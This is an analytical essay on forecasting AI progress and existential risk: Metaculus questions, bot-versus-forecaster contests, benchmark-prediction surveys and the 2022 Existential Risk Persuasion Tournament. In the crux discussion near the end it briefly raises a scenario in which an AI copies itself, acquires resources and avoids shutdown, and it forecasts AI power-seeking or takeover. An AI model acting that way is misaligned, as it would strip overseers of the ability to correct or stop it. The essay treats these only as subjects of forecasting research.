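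Part of the movement may come from a change in who was forecasting. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) called the drop to 2036 a massive update, and a commenter noted that the number of forecasters had risen by 25% in a month, from 284 to 354. The forecast might have dropped because people who already expected AI soon joined, without anyone changing their mind. The crowd was also very uncertain. In early 2025, the middle half of its probability on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) ran from October 2026 to April 2038.

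The scoring gives forecasters little reason to work hard on this question. Metaculus averages scores over the whole period until the scheduled closing date and counts any time after an early resolution as zero. If general AI arrived in April 2030, someone who had forecast well since 2020 would receive only about a twentieth of the average score she had earned up to then.

### AI systems against professional forecasters

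In July 2024 Metaculus began running contests for bots, programs that forecast with a language model and no human help. It now calls the series FutureEval. Each comparison between bots and human forecasters uses about 100 questions on politics, economics, technology, sport and other subjects that resolve within months. Ten paid "Pro" forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, have three days for each question and can discuss it with one another. The bots have an hour and a half and cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so that luck on the shared questions can't affect the selection. It then combines each team's forecasts on a question into one.

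The head-to-head score is a peer score with two participants. On a yes-or-no question it is 100 times the logarithm of the bots' probability for what happened divided by the Pros'. Below zero, the Pros are ahead:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
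| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about four-fifths of the probability the Pros gave it. By summer 2026 the difference was about a quarter of one per cent. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. Any remaining advantage for the Pros as a team is probably small, though this doesn't prove the teams are equal. Individually, Pros still took the top four places in a combined ranking of bots and Pros, and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the choice of bots matters a lot.

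Few people expected bots to match the Pros this soon. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast was that an AI program would become better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts in January 2031. As late as May 2026, Metaculus (2026) extended a linear trend to estimate that simple bots, with one prompt and no elaborate research process, would pass the Pros around June 2027. That estimate could still be right, because the bots that now match the Pros use much more elaborate software.

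ForecastBench, the ongoing test that Karger and colleagues introduced, has produced a similar result, though the evidence is weaker. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. But the institute had last polled superforecasters in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. It planned a new round for fall 2026.

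*Not So Fast* is a rebuttal from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer. The company objects that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are little different from questions a database can settle, and very different from the unprecedented situations its clients ask about. It also suspects the systems of copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had earlier shown a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. This second objection is much weaker against FutureEval, because the Pros' forecasts stay hidden and Metaculus favours questions that don't appear on other sites.

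Reported trading profits can't replace such contests, because founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it, while a contest scores everyone who enters. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), for example, repeats a founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market.

All these results concern questions that mostly resolve within months. They provide little evidence about whether a bot can forecast AI several years ahead, and the Pros' record on such forecasts is just as limited.

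### What cheap forecasts would change

The top prizewinners in Metaculus' fall 2025 contest spent about $1.40 per question. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a superforecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. He thinks this could make forecasts more useful for decisions, because people could ask about many alternatives and about what would make an outcome more or less likely, instead of getting one probability.

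Cheap bot forecasts also make long track records possible. With 99 shared questions in spring 2026, Metaculus could measure the gap between bots and Pros to within about 3.6 points either way. Reducing that margin to one point would take roughly 1,300 questions. A bot could answer them for under $2,000, but the Pros would have to answer them too, so cheap forecasts mainly help in comparing bots with each other.

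A long list of related questions can also contain less information than its length suggests. Metaculus gives related questions less weight, and its formula counts 64 questions about which team will win one basketball tournament as about six independent ones. Hundreds of questions about one AI company's next model could similarly all depend on a single guess about how good the model will be.

Developers also can't build a reliable record quickly by running a new bot on old questions. The answers may be in the model's training data, or the model may find them in a search, and telling it to ignore them doesn't work well. A forecast about 2035 can't be checked until 2035. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model several times, so the record will be for a version of the bot that nobody uses.

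Bots could be more immediately useful as a baseline for human forecasters. If a bot had assigned a probability to each prediction in the State of AI Report and each date in Brooks's tables when they were published, readers could tell whether those forecasters' hit rates were good. Someone has to collect the bot's forecasts at that time, because a bot with information about Waymo can no longer estimate how likely driverless taxis looked in 2018.

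## Contests to predict benchmark scores, 2021 to 2026

Metaculus's AI questions cover subjects as different as export bans and assembling model Ferraris, so its average score is hard to interpret. Benchmark contests are narrower, because many people predict the same few published scores for the same date. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned one on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for all four years. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was about $20 per question, too little to pay for much research.

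MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests video recognition. The fourth benchmark measures how well a program recognises small images from the CIFAR-10 set after someone has altered them to fool it.

| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
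| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the crowd expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The 52% forecast surprised Steinhardt, who had expected the problems to stay hard for some time. Google's language model Minerva came within two points of 52% three years early.

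Google published Minerva's score on the day of the deadline. If it had done so a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. A single date is therefore a poor test when scores jump. But timing doesn't explain the errors in the crowd's longer-range forecasts, because the record was 69.6% by June 2023.

Steinhardt considered whether his forecasters were bad. The pay was low, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range people could enter. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 score without that limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of its 2026 forecast. Eli Lifland, who had published his own forecasts for the Hypermind questions, thought a wider range might have prevented his miss on MMLU but probably not on MATH.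 Looking at older benchmarks might have helped more. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it.

Steinhardt also worried that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than expected while its robustness lagged. The evidence that robustness lagged is weak, since it comes from one benchmark, where the result was less than four points below the forecast and inside the crowd's interval.

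### Steinhardt grades his own reasoning

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) reports that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result, 86.4%, was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's crowd again badly underestimated MMLU, although its forecasts closed a month after his. Its median in July was 72.5%, and he pointed out then that combining the strengths of two existing models should already give 74.2%.

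Two good forecasts could be luck, so he also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. For MATH, he had listed possible improvements and how many points each might add. He had allowed about 6 points for a larger and better-trained model, though he doubted that one would appear. GPT-4 was such a model, and he now estimates that its size and training added about 11 points. He had forgotten that larger models usually get more training data. He had also forgotten that a new record-holder could be worse than the old one in some respects. GPT-4, for example, had less training specific to mathematics.

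Steinhardt's list included better ways of choosing among a model's many attempted answers. The paper that set the record included one worth about 10 points, but it didn't count because the researchers had trained it on data that the rules excluded. Soon afterwards, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH using a program that could run code, and readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether that should count for later deadlines. One of them, who had helped collect the human scores for MATH, said that calculators were against the rules. He cited a comment he had left under a Metaculus question early in 2022, but another reader couldn't find that restriction in the question itself.

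Steinhardt also changed his mind about AI experts. In 2022, based on hallway conversations, he thought they were even worse forecasters than the Hypermind crowd. A year later he ranked the experts in a formal tournament above its superforecasters. He suspects the experts did better there than in conversation partly because they think harder when they have to write down a distribution and might win something for it.

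### AI Digest's survey for 2025

Late in 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, and 421 people responded. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers in January 2026 with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*.

The respondents were not typical of AI researchers, let alone the public. Of the 73% who claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents expected it by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

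Their median forecasts are below. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and more than a third did. The last column shows how often those ranges contained the result.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
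| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
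| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts mostly accurate, apart from Cybench. This slightly overstates the accuracy of the OSWorld forecast, because Epoch AI later corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the error. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the forecasters' ranges contained the result, close to the intended 80%, so as a group they were not badly overconfident, except on revenue.

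The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost exactly right, largely by coincidence. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open, which changed two of the starting values. On FrontierMath, the median was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, and the overall median fell between them. Epoch AI's own analyst, Anson Ho, also read too much into o3, and in May 2025 he expected the score to end the year clearly above 50%.

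An individual's rank also depends on when they answered. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st out of 413 on the leaderboard, but eighth among the 138 who answered before OpenAI announced o3. Cotra came third overall, although she answered a week before the announcement.

### What the written reasons revealed

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. On Cybench, some wrote that the tasks looked hard, without extrapolating from past scores. Others reasoned that companies would avoid reporting a high score because it would look like evidence of dangerous hacking ability. Both mistakes lower a forecast, and the median of 62% doesn't show which one people made. A chart of past scores would help someone who ignored the trend, but not someone who expected companies to withhold high scores.

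Respondents who expected very high scores on SWE-bench Verified overestimated the result despite good arguments. They pointed out that companies train specifically for the benchmark, that its tasks suit models that reason at length, and that scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they are climbing steeply. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that the score stopped at about 81%. Flawed questions probably explain only part of the shortfall, since they make up an estimated 5% to 10% of the benchmark. On RE-Bench, some people forecast scores above 1.82, roughly the highest possible average according to the survey's background notes, probably because they hadn't looked at the limit.

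The rationales were most useful on the revenue question, which asked for annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve). In a fast-growing company, annualised December revenue is much higher than the year's actual total, so anyone who forecast the total would have come out too low. Of the 33 people who gave reasons, nine mentioned annualised revenue, two were clearly thinking of the full year, and 22 gave reasons too vague to classify. This is weak evidence that most had understood the question. Lifland pointed out, more persuasively, that the survey's starting figure was itself annualised, so anyone who multiplied it by an expected growth rate would have produced an annualised forecast, however they read the question.

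Cotra (2026) is a good example of a real misreading. She forecast $17 billion, and the companies' total revenue for 2025 was very close to that, so at first she thought she had found her mistake. She then realised that she must have multiplied the starting figure, in which case the misreading made no difference. She was reconstructing her reasoning a year later, and a note written at the time would have been better evidence.

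The starting figure of $4.7 billion was also out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the combined total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct base, so the outdated figure accounts for perhaps two-fifths of the miss. Epoch AI thinks it accounts for less, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling would have given $19.2 billion. Either way, most of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold in a year.

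### Risk levels and public concern

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. Under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, the company rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas.

| Risk area | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
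| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None; OpenAI removed the category |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

Treating the medians as the crowd's probabilities gives an average Brier score of 0.26 on the three resolved questions, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. A model could reach "high" either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training meaningful help to create one. One reason for the 30% forecast was that many respondents thought truly novel threats were beyond current models, and Epoch AI agrees. These respondents also doubted that models could help novices much, but GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition.

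Forecasts of public concern erred in the opposite direction. The few people who forecast more than 5% mostly expected job losses or worries about AI safety to capture the public's attention. Epoch AI suspects that the rest picked a round number such as 1% or 2%. Epoch AI also suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects than on benchmarks partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

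In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland also suggests that the world would "naively" seem to be on track for human-level machine intelligence in 2030, since the respondents were about right on benchmarks and their median date for that milestone was 2030. The survey gives little support for this. Respondents who expected the milestone after 2030 had forecast slower benchmark progress and scored slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be chance. Someone can also predict rapid benchmark gains and still expect human-level AI to take decades, because they think the benchmarks leave out most of what matters.

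### Problems with resolving the questions

OpenAI deleted the persuasion category in April 2025, and nobody who had forecast on it received a score. The question's wording depended on a company document that OpenAI could rewrite. OpenAI also assigned the risk ratings itself, so forecasters had to predict how capable its models would be and how much risk the company would be willing to admit.

The RE-Bench forecast of 1.1 was very close to the final score of 1.13, the best measured result. Gemini 3 Pro achieved that score on only five of the seven tasks. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, either of which might have done better, so the forecast may have been too low for the best model available.

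Other measures changed between the forecast and the result. A major update to OSWorld in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages. The 24% starting score on FrontierMath came from OpenAI, while the final score came from Epoch AI, whose scores are often somewhat lower. Epoch AI's own best score for o3 was 18.7%. Using that as the starting score, the gain during 2025 was 22 points instead of 17.

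Lifland chose the scoring method and made the final decisions about outcomes, and some of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project were competing. He kept his own name off the leaderboard for that reason. Most outcomes were published figures, which limited his discretion, but cases such as RE-Bench required judgment.

### The 2026 survey

The next edition closed on 25 January 2026. Entrants predicted benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. Some of the rules address problems from the year before. A model released in 2026 but tested later can still count, at Lifland's discretion. A system's computing power may not cost more than paying a person to do the same task, and the system may not submit many attempts for an automatic grader to choose the best.

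One survey question concerns how fast METR's time horizon is growing. A play-money Manifold market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, describes the calculation. A straight line is fitted to the logarithm of time horizon against release date for every model that set a record in the preceding twelve months, and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the line's slope. Fitting a line makes the answer less dependent on one lucky measurement, although there may be only about seven models to fit. In March 2026, traders' odds implied a median of about 3.9 months. In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months, though the survey's formula could give a slightly different number.

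The survey also asked respondents to predict the year's highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one number. The highest score in January was 154, and the index had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra's own median of 169 almost exactly matched that trend. By April, the odds on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 174. If Epoch AI changes the scale, Lifland can adjust the scores or declare the question ambiguous.

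The survey measured public opinion as the share of Americans who tell the pollster YouGov that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, minus the share who say the reverse. A trader on the Manifold market *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* gave the previous result as −11 points. Cotra was following a different poll, in which optimists outnumbered pessimists by 4.4 points. A question that asked only whether Americans felt positive about AI could have resolved either way, so it was sensible to specify the pollster and the acceptable wordings.

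Uplift is much harder to measure. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI doubles the speed of coding. It also cites a METR study that found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April, the average estimate was 4 times. Even a forecaster who understood the technology perfectly could be wrong by a factor of three, depending on whose estimate resolves the question.

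Cotra also published her own median forecasts for the end of 2026. They are one person's forecasts rather than the survey's, but she had come third the year before. The latest figures below for mathematics and revenue come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and the latest figure for time horizons comes from Kinniment and colleagues.

| Measure | Around the start of 2026 | Cotra's median for the end of 2026 | Latest value |
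|---|---|---|---|
| METR 50% time horizon | 4.8 hours | 24 hours | Up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks (November) |
| FrontierMath, original three tiers | 40.7% | About 80% | 94% (September) |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $100 billion without xAI (July) |

Cotra forecast that revenue would grow from $30.5 billion to $110 billion. She called this a roughly fivefold increase, which was her best guess at the growth in 2025, but it is only a 3.6-fold increase. The forecast was probably too low again. Her time-horizon forecast looks nearly exact, but METR measured the latest value on different tasks.

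She also made ten predictions that no benchmark measures, and gave each about an 80% chance of being right. She expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests but not a wedding for 100. She did not expect it to be able to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reviewed the ten predictions five months before they were due. After a run of AI proofs, she had considered the prediction about the paper clearly wrong, but on a closer look she found it more ambiguous. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, which makes that prediction very hard to defend.

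## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 and its scoring in 2025

Some of the sharpest disagreements about AI concern the rest of the century, well beyond the few months or years that benchmark contests run. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger runs with Tetlock and Josh Rosenberg, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other causes would kill much or all of humanity by 2030, 2050 or 2100, and also answered questions that would resolve within a few years. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether forecasters who were more accurate on the short-run questions tended to hold a particular view on the long-run ones.

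Karger describes the motive for the tournament in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Many people cited the risk estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, but those were one person's numbers. Other estimates used definitions of an AI disaster so different that nobody could compare them.

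### From private forecasts to team arguments

The 169 participants were split into groups of 89 and 80, one of superforecasters and the other of experts, though published summaries disagree about which was larger. The experts included AI researchers at leading laboratories, graduate students in synthetic biology, and think-tank generalists who study existential risk.

The organisers count 172 questions, apparently treating each deadline as a separate question. Every participant had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction, and each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run topics. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, and their definition of an AI-caused existential catastrophe was about three pages long.

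From June to October 2022, the participants went through four stages. They first forecast alone, then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team reviewed the other teams' conclusions. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total.

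The prizes rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), called for explanations that would change other people's views "in the right direction". A rationale was supposed to earn credit only if it made other people's forecasts more accurate.

### Paying for forecasts about 2100

Ordinary scoring gives forecasters little reason to work hard on a question about 2100, because the prize would come too late. For such questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what another group will answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing people with strong track records into two independent teams and making each person's prize inversely proportional to the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

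Forecasters can win under such a rule without careful work. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Whichever number they share, none of them gains by switching alone, so the lazy answers are as stable as the careful one. But if Anna always does the serious modelling, and the others know that someone in the group will, Bob and Charlie can win only by doing it too, which makes the careful answer the only stable one.

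This argument wrongly assumes that everyone who does the work will arrive at the same number for AI risk. Suppose an expert believes that AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction, but expects superforecasters to say 0.4% however hard they think. If the prize depends on their median, she should report 0.4%, which would hide her own belief about AI. Participants therefore needed a way to state their own beliefs separately from their predictions of other people's. The risk estimates below are their own beliefs.

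Forecasters might also leave out information that the other team is unlikely to have, such as an article in a little-read language. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in an experiment that randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, a proper score based on real outcomes, or a control group with no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. The experiment needed questions with known answers, though, so it can't establish that the method works for forecasts about 2100. In a second study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Nobody can observe what would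 have happened under the policies the government didn't choose, so those estimates can't be checked against outcomes either.

### Experts and superforecasters on 2100

The table gives the main long-run forecasts. A catastrophe means that at least 10% of humanity dies within five years. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
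|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | Almost the same |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

The near-agreement about asteroids suggests that experts don't give higher probabilities for every unlikely disaster. Geological history provides a base rate for asteroid impacts, but nothing comparable exists for AI.

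The two groups disagreed much less about when AI would become very capable than about the consequences. Experts expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and superforecasters expected it in 2060. Their median dates for an AI having written three New York Times bestsellers were 2038 and 2050, respectively. Experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In their written arguments, the less worried participants expected regulation and human caution to keep dangerous systems out of use, and were more hopeful that researchers would work out how to give AI acceptable goals.

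Four months of paid argument hardly changed either side's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when their forecasts are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. They point out that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. But someone without this bias would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100 if they thought AI becomes dangerous only once it greatly exceeds human ability. Karger and colleagues also found that the same people overestimated how worried the other participants were about the long run, a factual mistake that is harder to explain without bias.

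It is also unclear how literally to take the small probabilities. Karger notes that most research on eliciting forecasts uses questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. People may be bad at distinguishing 0.4% from 3%, even when they try to report exactly what they believe.

In *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander offered a simpler reason for the lack of movement. He wrote that many participants had probably never encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also covering a dozen other subjects.

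### Looking for questions that would change minds

The institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*) recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants a median of 31. In one-to-one video calls, members of each side had to summarise the other's position.

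The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
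| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people at the mental work in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small change in the concerned group's median. Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited the political response to AI after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned the kind of point the sceptics were raising, about how often other species had died out after humans appeared. The sceptics' own initial forecasts ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%, a factor of 30 million.

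Both sides could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for their disagreement. This project weakens Alexander's objection but can't rule it out, because it involved only 22 hand-picked people and the concerned group put in less than half as many hours as the sceptics.

The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of the resulting questions and spent about an hour on each of four. For each question, a participant estimated the chance of a "yes" and gave a conditional forecast of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". These numbers must fit together:

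P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe if yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe if no)

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative crux for a forecaster who starts at 25%. She thinks a "yes" has a 20% chance and would lower her forecast to 6.2%, while a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the chance of each answer, must equal her original 25%. A good crux is a question whose two answers would lead to very different forecasts, and neither answer is almost certain beforehand.

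The crux expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. It would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the concerned group's.

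A single question could settle most of a disagreement this large, although the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that this probably isn't possible, since the two sides would then already disagree less. Suppose both sides agreed that a certain discovery would mean a 25% chance of catastrophe and that its absence would mean none, but one side thought the discovery 80% likely and the other 0.5%. Their forecasts would be 20% and about 0.1%, very close to the real ones, and learning whether the discovery had happened would end the disagreement. The participants looked for such a question and didn't find one, so most of their disagreement seems to be about what this decade's events would imply, or about events after 2030.

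Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI capability were weak cruxes, although public arguments about AI risk often depend on them. The concerned group would have learned most from progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems actually seeking power. They tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. They started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that humans had driven many large animals to extinction.

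Agreement about harm was closest over the next 1,000 years. The last row of the table also counts less complete disasters, such as AI halving the human population or making people's lives miserable. This wider range of outcomes, as well as the longer period, may explain why the sceptics came closer to agreeing.

### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports how participants did on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups had expected much slower progress on AI, including on MATH and MMLU, two benchmarks where progress had also surprised Hypermind's forecasters, and on QuALITY, which tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages. In July 2025, AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International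 Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants had some warning, because Google published Minerva's large improvement on MATH in the tournament's first month, and they could revise their forecasts until the end of October. ChatGPT came out a month after that deadline. The experts' median date for the Olympiad was 2030, about five years too late, and the superforecasters' was 2035, about ten years too late.

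The size of the experts' advantage on the Olympiad question depends on the scoring rule. The table treats each group's figure as a single forecast and also shows the penalties it would have received if AI had not won gold.

| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Domain experts (8.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty | 0.955 | 0.835 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Brier penalty without the gold | 0.001 | 0.007 |
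| Logarithmic penalty without the gold | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Both groups scored much worse than they would have by answering 50%. The superforecasters' penalty is 14% higher than the experts' on the Brier score and 54% higher on the logarithmic score. The gap is larger on the logarithmic score because that score depends on the ratio between probabilities, and the experts had given the result 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters had. On either score, the experts' 8.6% is the better forecast if events that look this unlikely happen more than about 5% of the time.

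One Olympiad can't establish how often they do. Multiplying the experts' advantage across all four results gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of their forecasts, but this assumes the results were independent, and all four resulted from the same rapid improvement in language models. They are closer to one large surprise, which the experts had considered unlikely and the superforecasters very unlikely.

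### Climate technology, simple rules and medians

The experts expected more of technology than the superforecasters did, which made their climate forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

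The groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

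Individual participants, though, beat neither the no-change baseline nor the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. This makes the overall comparison a poor guide to forecasting AI. A no-change rule would have done terribly on the AI benchmarks, so its good overall result must have come from other questions.

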